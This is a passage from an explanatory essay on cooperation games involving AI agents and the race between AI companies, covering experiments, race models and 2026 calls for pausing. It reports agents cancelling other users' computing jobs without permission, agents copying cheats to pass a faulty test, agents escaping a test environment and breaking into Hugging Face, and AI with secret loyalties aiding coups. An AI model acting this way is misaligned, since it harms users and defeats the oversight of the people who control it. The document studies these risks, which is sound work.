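Part of the difference arises because half the opponents in the repeated games always defected. Wording matters too. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from their prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models defected 91 per cent of the time on average. A model that cooperates in a laboratory game may therefore behave differently when a company asks it to set prices.

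Cobben and colleagues also added institutions to the scenarios. Telling both players that a trusted mediator would advise them raised the share of socially best choices by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. In the game of chicken, crashes rose from 6 per cent of games to 38 per cent with contracts and 26 per cent with messages. When a contract or message indicated that the other side would swerve, the model often drove straight on.

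### Agents that share a budget or a road

Most people who use an agent will want it to serve them rather than strangers. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups where each user had their own agent with groups where one agent served everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for AI computing that was too small for all their jobs. In two others, programmers shared a deadline for adding code to a project, and patients competed for appointments at a full clinic. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when separate agents could message each other.

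| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Code deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 85% | 70% |

Greed explains little of this. When the number of agents sharing the computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In a fourth setting, where agents placed group orders and made group bookings, one user's special request reached, at least 94 per cent of the time, the agent that completed the order. But messages could arrive too late to be taken into account, and the agent had the request in view only 47 to 67 per cent of the time.

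GPT and Qwen agents harmed other users by cancelling or shrinking their computing jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more total value, so measuring only the group's output would not show the harm to the people who lost their work.

Simple rules helped a great deal. In groups of four and eight, adding a lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first produced better results than using one agent for everyone. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. But only someone in charge can appoint a lead or impose rules, and agents acting for strangers may meet in settings where no one is in charge.

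Agents built on the same model can also fail because they reason alike. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When they added a sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. The agents were choosing badly even for themselves, so this isn't a social dilemma. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44.

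Making the agents less alike can help. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents divided jobs between two services. They completed more jobs when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents can also learn from each other to break rules. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report the fault. Agents in teams could see a record of their teammates' earlier work.

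| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

In the first round, when the record was empty and agents had no example to copy, 33 per cent of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the agents' instructions saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated.

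In the Zurich experiments, punishing free riders made people contribute more. Rejecting an agent's cheat was less effective, perhaps because the rejected code still showed others how to pass the test. Warnings worked better. In networks of 256 agents, one of them a planted cheater, cheating reached 30 per cent after three rounds if honest agents stayed silent, but 12 per cent if they posted warnings. Warnings had much less effect once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted.

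Most of these figures come from a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the task. The habit also didn't always last, as all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rules when they moved on to a second problem.

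### Agents that return cooperation

Machines could also make cooperation easier. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) simulates public goods games with five players, some of them AI agents. The game multiplies each coin in the pot by r and splits the total equally, so a player gets back r/5 of each coin they contribute and loses money on it unless r is at least 5.

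Agents that always contribute don't change this calculation, because a free rider benefits from their coins too. Letting players control the agents doesn't help either, because players make the agents contribute while keeping their own coins. Agents that copy a player, however, give that player a reason to contribute. If a share ρ of the other four players are copying agents, contributing one coin brings in another 4ρ coins. The player gets back r(1 + 4ρ)/5, so contributing pays when

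r ≥ 5 / (1 + 4ρ).

| Share of the other players who are copying agents | Lowest r at which contributing pays |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| 25% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1.67 |
| 100% | 1 |

The model assumes that every agent in a group copies the same player. Suppose instead that a group has three people and two agents, and each agent copies one of the three people at random. When a person contributes a coin, the agents then add two thirds of a coin on average instead of two coins, and the lowest r rises from 1.67 to 3. Mistakes also weaken the effect. If both agents copy the same person but each does the opposite one time in four, the lowest r is 2.5.

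The agents must also know what a person has done before they can copy it, and someone has to pay for the agents' contributions. An owner would save money by switching to an agent that never contributes, so a government might have to require agents to copy people. Real people may fail to notice that the agents are copying them, whereas Hintze and Adami's simulated players had thousands of generations to adapt. If people did notice, even those who feel no guilt about exploiting a machine would have a selfish reason to cooperate with it.

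### The power to refuse an order

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. David Hume observed in 1741 that even a tyrant who drives his subjects like animals has to persuade his own soldiers. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that if AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a leader would no longer need those people's consent. A head of state could commission systems that obey only him. Developers could build secret loyalties into systems that other institutions then use. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup or break into military computers. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought,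 discusses the argument in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

If an order needs fifty people to carry it out, at least one will probably refuse, even if each has only a 5 per cent chance of refusing. But fifty copies of one model may all respond the same way. If they do, a 5 per cent chance of refusal means the order goes through 95 per cent of the time. If the developers have trained the model to refuse such orders reliably, all fifty copies will refuse. The strength of refusal as a check would then depend on whoever controls the training.

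One objection is that human refusal was never a reliable check. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but other officers obeyed and the army killed hundreds of people, possibly more. Still, a ruler who can't be sure his army will obey has a reason to be cautious, and he would lose that reason if he had machines that always obeyed.

Refusal to obey orders can also threaten a legitimate government. Military coups usually begin when officers disobey the government, and the police in Espírito Santo stopped work to force the state to pay them more. Machines that obeyed the law rather than their commander could prevent both coups and police strikes, but they would need some way to decide what the law requires when a president and a court disagree.

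A would-be dictator would also have to trust the machines. Someone else might have tampered with them, or they might pursue aims of their own, and he would have few people left to help him stop them. This could deter a cautious leader, but a reckless one might go ahead anyway and lose control of them.

The argument also concerns future AI, since today's systems work mainly on computers and can't patrol a city. AI could replace officials who read files or monitor communications long before it replaced soldiers. A government might therefore need fewer people to identify its opponents but still need people to arrest them.

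Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, that independent experts check the systems for secret loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most capable ones. In the die-roll experiments, specific prohibitions worked better than general appeals to fairness, which suggests that a rule against helping with a coup should name particular acts, such as arresting legislators or disobeying a court. Sharing access would let a parliament or court use equally capable AI to look for signs of a plot.

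## The AI race in models and in the laboratory

The companies that develop AI compete with each other too, and they could use the resources they spend on safety to get ahead instead. Researchers have used mathematical models to work out when this pressure would make rivals careless, and have asked people and language models to play simplified versions of the race.

### The first model of the race

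*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model of an AI race. Several teams try to build an AI system so powerful that the first one built determines what happens to everybody. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system doesn't cause a disaster. A disaster leaves every team with nothing, however careful the losers were.

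The danger in the model depends on the teams' enmity, e, which is how much they mind losing to each other. If e is 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then gets a payoff of about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. The most safety the leader can afford without tempting the second team to overtake is therefore

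s = Δ / e,

or full safety if the lead is at least e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If enmity doubles, the chance rises to 80 per cent.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give a formula for the average risk when each team's capability is random. The table shows the result for capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, along with the risk in the same model when no team knows any capability, even its own.

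| Teams | Enmity | Risk when nobody knows any capability | Risk when everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the top two are then usually closer together. More surprisingly, *Racing to the precipice* concludes that information about where the teams stand also raises the risk. Without it, a team can only guess that a small cut to safety would slightly improve its chance of winning, but a team that knows it is just behind can see that a small cut would win the race, so the leader has to cut safety as well. Teams that discover a wide gap can be more careful, but on average this doesn't offset the added risk when the race is close.

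Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, in which every firm promises to give away part of any enormous profits it makes from AI. Losing the race then matters less, just as it would if enmity were lower. If two fully hostile firms each pledge half the prize to causes they value as much as their own profits, enmity falls from 1 to 0.5 and the risk in the last column falls from 67 to 42 per cent. The firms have most to gain from signing when the race is most dangerous. But a winner powerful enough to disrupt the courts could refuse to pay, and the clause reduces the danger only if firms expect the winner to keep its promise.

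### An experiment with pairs of players

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other. A later model, *To regulate or not* (2019), divides the race into rounds and makes only the unsafe developer bear the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a version of this game on volunteers recruited online, 340 of whom finished it.

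Each player ran an imaginary company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. A player earned 1 point in a round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had taken more steps won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

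A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Both players faced this risk after a tie, but a player who lost the race did not.

Two players who always choose Safe each expect 59 points, 50 from the shared prize and 9 from the rounds. Two who always choose Unsafe each expect 50 + 18 = 68 points before accounting for the risk of a setback, and 68 × (1 − risk) after.

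| Maximum risk | Always Unsafe against Safe (T) | Both Safe (R) | Both Unsafe (P) | Always Safe against Unsafe (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, the race is a deadlock, because both players earn more when both are Unsafe. Mutual safety becomes better for both only when the maximum risk exceeds about 13 per cent. For players who make the same choice throughout, the race is a prisoner's dilemma from there to about 51 per cent, and a stag hunt at 60 and 90 per cent.

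But players can change their minds during the race, which makes restraint harder. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe just once wins by half a step. Even when the maximum chance of a setback is 90 per cent, one Unsafe choice carries only a 10 per cent chance, and the player expects about 99 points instead of 59. Always choosing Safe is therefore not an equilibrium in any of the three groups. Fernández Domingos and Han found that starting Safe and then copying the rival, as in tit for tat, was an equilibrium at 90 per cent but not at 10 or 60.

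### What made people choose Unsafe

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. From the second round onwards, people in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time.

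The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The difference between this group and the 60 per cent group may not be due to risk alone, because South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group but only 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. Once the analysis controlled for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

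The results did not support the researchers' predictions, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were about 2.4 times as high, controlling for who was ahead. Players whose first choice was Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose it again. Since the researchers didn't assign anyone to lead or fall behind, these patterns could also reflect what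 the players had done earlier in the race.

### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. The table compares the models' first five rounds with the human players'.

| Player | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
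| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

The models' play was much less varied than people's. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. Humans used all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's races fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did on average, but more than half of its races fitted none of the patterns.

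Claude Opus 5 responded to the risk far more than people did. It almost always chose Unsafe at the lowest risk level, 10 per cent, and almost never at the highest, 90 per cent. This matches the payoffs, because two players who behave alike earn more by playing Unsafe at the lowest level and Safe at the highest.

Among the models tested this way, telling a model that it was running a company with a high appetite for risk, instead of a very low one, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. A company could therefore change how its AI agents race by rewriting one sentence of their instructions. In people, measured appetite for risk made almost no difference to Unsafe play.

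It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. When Pham and colleagues tested an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. They didn't report the same test for the models in the table, which may do better.

In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict more unsafe choices with more rivals, but neither rate rose steadily. The payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players, so this is weak evidence against the prediction.

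### When should a leader slow down?

In the experiment, one player's recklessness couldn't cause a disaster for the other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that share the danger and can respond to each other. They ask when such firms would choose pacing (advancing no faster than safety research allows) without a government forcing them to.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between a standstill and full speed. Safety research advances at a constant rate below full speed. A disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the level that safety research can handle. It could then happen at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink as its rival's increases.

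Suppose that a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 40 per cent a year, that its rival's progress at full speed lowers them by 20 per cent, and that safety research moves at half speed. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is the same however far capability has passed the limit. If both firms race, their profits grow by 20 per cent a year until a disaster occurs. If both pace, they grow by 10 per cent a year with no risk. Both firms then do better by racing if the risk is below 10 per cent a year.

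The calculation changes if the rival will race regardless. A firm that also races still increases its profits by 20 per cent a year, while the profits of one that slows to half speed don't grow. Slowing down for a while is therefore worthwhile only if the risk is above 20 per cent a year.

| Yearly risk once capability passes the limit | Equilibrium for firms that start level at the limit |
|---|---|
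| Below 10% | Racing, which both firms prefer |
| 10% to 20% | Racing or pacing, though both prefer pacing |
| Above 20% | Pacing |

In the middle range, the firms face something like a stag hunt, because each is willing to pace if the other will. Below 10 per cent, they are in a deadlock, but only because the model includes nothing except their profits. At a steady risk of 9 per cent a year, the chance of a disaster within ten years is about 60 per cent. The firms would still race, though everyone else might strongly prefer them to pace.

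A leader's best choice depends on how the other firm will respond. In the middle range, a firm with a small lead at the safety limit should slow down and let its rival catch up if the rival will then pace as well. If the rival will keep racing, the leader gives up its advantage and gains only a short period of safety. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, slowing down against such a rival earns the leader about 1.5 per cent less than racing from the start.

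A leader that has already passed the limit may do best to pause completely while safety research catches up. But its existing systems remain dangerous during the pause, and a long pause means losing years of growth. If capability is far enough past the limit, even two evenly matched firms do better to keep racing and accept the risk. Firms that would have paced themselves if they had started in time may therefore refuse to pause later, when the danger is greater.

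Faster safety research usually makes pacing easier, because firms that pace give up less growth. If safety research moved at three quarters of full speed in the example, the two thresholds would fall from 10 and 20 per cent to 5 and 10 per cent. But faster research would not necessarily end the race. Suppose instead that the risk starts at zero and rises as capability moves further past the limit. When safety research is almost as fast as the firms, racing firms pull away from it very slowly, so racing is also less dangerous. Racing then remains an equilibrium unless the risk rises steeply enough with distance past the limit.

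### Hidden progress and the value of openness

As in other repeated games, cooperation is harder to sustain when cheating takes longer to discover. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that speeds up work on an unreleased AI system can build a lasting lead before the other firm responds. The table extends the earlier example, assuming that firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year.

| Yearly risk once capability passes the limit | Longest delay before discovery that still allows pacing |
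|---|---|
| 11% | 6 months |
| 12% | 13 months |
| 15% | 3 years |

Pacing fails below 10 per cent even if discovery is immediate, and above 20 per cent it can last however long discovery takes. Between these values, outside inspectors who report on unreleased models could make pacing possible by speeding up discovery.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information increased the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it helped. The results differ because of what firms can do with the information. In the first model, teams learn how close the race is and then choose their level of safety once, so they can only use what they learn to decide how much safety to cut. In the second, each firm can see its rival speed up and respond, and both have a reason to hold back because they expect that response. Openness about capabilities is therefore safer when firms can also see and respond to each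 other's next move.

A large enough danger makes rivals hold back in some models, but not in all. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors deploy early however large the catastrophe, because waiting risks coming second. A firm has little reason to wait if it expects a rival to cause the shared disaster anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold back because each may expect the other to do the same.

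### More firms and less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of competitors affects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between safety and speed, which makes it more likely to finish first. If the same total resources are split among more firms, each devotes a larger share to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

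With enough competitors, firms keep racing even when they expect to lose overall. Suppose five equal firms compete for a prize of 100, and there is a 40 per cent chance of a disaster that costs every firm 50, including any that stayed out. Each racer expects to gain 0.6 × 100 / 5 = 12 from the prize and lose 0.4 × 50 = 20 from the disaster, a net loss of 8. If one firm dropped out and the disaster remained just as likely, that firm would expect to lose 20. Although all five would be better off if nobody raced, no firm gains by dropping out alone.

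In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (2026), Dziuda says that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Bueno de Mesquita adds that this could explain why some companies call for regulation while continuing to race. A rule that binds all of them would let each slow down without being overtaken.

This model also complicates the case for limiting the computing power available to AI developers, because limits could backfire in an industry with only a few of them. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are many firms, it also makes AGI more dangerous. But when there are few enough firms for AGI to be worth having on average, extra resources make it safer, because firms spend more of them on safety.

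In the Chicago model, one firm can also sometimes start a slowdown by making a believable commitment to spend more on safety. Its rivals then have less reason to hurry, so they slow down too. A public project that put safety first could have a similar effect.

Competition can also delay AI deployment. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may deploy too early to gain an advantage, but may also wait to learn from a rival's experience with a risky technology. Early deployment is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. Fewer firms would therefore not always bring deployment closer to the best time.

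### From two players to an industry

Participants spent about 20 minutes on the experiment and decided alone. Companies decide as groups, and groups usually defect more than individuals do, though companies' reputations and objections from their staff may hold them back. The experiment also left out any harm to outsiders. People who risk only a £2 prize may be more or less careful when the danger is to others.

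In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two firms can't affect how fast safety research advances. Real companies do some of this research themselves, so a company could help prevent a disaster by moving staff from capability work to safety, as well as by slowing down. But if rivals could use the results for free, safety research would be a public good, and companies could free ride on each other's work.

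A third firm would make pacing harder to sustain. In the model, the most advanced firm determines the danger for everyone. If two firms pace and a third races, the two lose profits to it and soon face the same risk as if they had raced. Each firm would therefore need to expect both of the others to pace, or be able to stop one that raced.

The models also assume that everyone agrees on how dangerous the race is. In the earlier example, a firm that puts the risk at 5 per cent a year does better by racing even if its rival would pace. A rival that puts the risk at 25 per cent would want to slow down, but its promise to pace could not persuade the first firm to do the same. It would need evidence that changed the first firm's estimate, or a penalty that made racing unprofitable whatever that firm believed.

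## AI companies in 2026: calls to slow down together

Between June and November 2026, several rival AI companies called for ways to slow their race, and two postponed training new models. They signed no binding agreement among themselves, and American competition law might forbid one. Most of their steps were statements of intent, though a few let outsiders see what a company was doing. The proposals that would change the payoffs most require government action.

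### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, publish policies on which dangers they test for and which safeguards they promise. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it adds little to the overall risk.

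In 2023 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

These policies work a little like tit for tat. A company that can relax its rules when a rival cheats loses less by being careful, so it can more easily promise safeguards. But one careless company can then lower the standard for everyone.

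### The June offer and the staff statement

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to call for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By then Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code. Anthropic warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without meaningful human oversight. The company said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

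A company that sincerely offers to slow down with its rivals is playing a stag hunt, because it would rather do that than race ahead while they hold back. But Anthropic's offer committed it to nothing, because nobody could yet verify a pause. Anthropic added that pausing alone would only change which company was in front. In 2023, tens of thousands of people had signed a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asking companies to pause for six months, but no company did.

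On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in forced the company to pause training. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the threshold OpenAI calls "critical", at which it has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI did not confirm this, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had paused because of this pledge or for another reason.

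A week later, on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. OpenAI accepted in its response, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, that the world would need to pace AI at some point.

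The staff statement did not change the companies' payoffs or make their conduct easier to observe. It could still help if the companies are in a stag hunt, because signatures from senior people at rival companies are some evidence that the others would hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, that evidence would make no difference, because each company does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do.

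### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the entire internet. His plan would let companies keep training models but require them to take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it.

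| Step | Who has to act | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Each company | Makes conduct visible |
| Common safety standards and limits on speed in democratic countries | Companies and governments | Changes payoffs if breaking the limits brings a penalty |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Governments | States an intention until they can verify compliance |

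Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman, Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed the essay within hours, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *AI*, but their backing didn't oblige them to slow down. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, disagreed with the essay. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

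### Why competition law may forbid a pact

Rivals that agree to slow down are cooperating in the technical sense, as are rivals that agree to keep prices high. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against the harm, but they condemn some kinds, usually including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead argues that a court could put a joint pause in this category, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

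Even a court that weighed the benefits might reject safety as a defence. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, saying that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models.

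| Arrangement | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Higher, because one company's failed test still limits another's output |
| The companies sign a pact with each other | Highest |

The notifications, checks and penalties that help a pact to slow down hold together would also be evidence in court of an illegal agreement. The companies could face years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials did not. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against a pact that the courts would eventually have upheld.

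In a statement published on 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged companies to agree among themselves immediately on how fast to proceed (New York State Assembly, 2026). Their request doesn't exempt anyone from federal law. Felstead suggests that federal competition authorities explain which safety agreements they would tolerate. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies because it could be used to hide ordinary collusion. A law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would largely remove the legal problem, because a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its rivals.

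### The White House Accord

President Donald Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's four commitments. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor make its own assessment, and give the reports to an independent committee of its board.

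None of these commitments limits how fast a company may advance. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", is voluntary and contains no fines, so it leaves the reward for racing unchanged. Audits could make companies' conduct more visible, but the reports go to each company's own board, so rivals and the public may never learn of a breach.

The companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Downs and his colleagues' objection to shallow treaties also applies here, since good compliance would be weak evidence that the accord worked if it required little change. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start". The signatories wrote that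 it might make sense to turn the four steps into law later.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The outside evaluators in Amodei's first step would work alongside a company's staff, as government supervisors do in some banks. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, this kind of access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. All four publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

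Evaluators can see a company's unreleased models, so they could quickly expose a broken promise to slow down. METR has already published a finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Evaluators can report a breach but not penalise it. Companies also choose whether to let evaluators in, and a company that planned to cheat would have the strongest reason to refuse. Reports could even speed up the race if a company learned from them that it was only just behind, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

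### A law with five parts

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises its five principles.

| Proposed rule | Effect on the race |
|---|---|
| Companies assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Makes conduct visible |
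| Government or licensed testers can block training and releases | Makes conduct visible and changes payoffs |
| Evaluators work inside each company | Makes conduct visible |
| Companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one | Changes payoffs |
| Companies can't train or deploy models beyond certain capabilities without matching gains in safety | Changes payoffs |

The waiting period would reduce T, the payoff for racing ahead of a rival that holds back. A company that builds a better model can normally use it immediately to build the next, extending its lead. Amodei proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so rivals could use much of the wait to catch up.

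The wait would also matter more as AI research sped up. The table shows how many generations of models a company could build in a year if it did no useful research while waiting.

| Research time for each new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 3.8 |

Real companies would keep working with their older models, so the slowdown would be smaller than these figures suggest. Regulators would also need a reliable measure of capability, or a company could split one large advance into several small ones that the rule wouldn't cover.

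These five principles remain a proposal until Congress passes a law. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay the same day, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Their essay is also a statement of intention, but it shows that the two rivals want some of the same rules.

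### What the companies did

Anthropic took several steps of its own in the autumn. It postponed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from November to at least January. It now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. The company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others.

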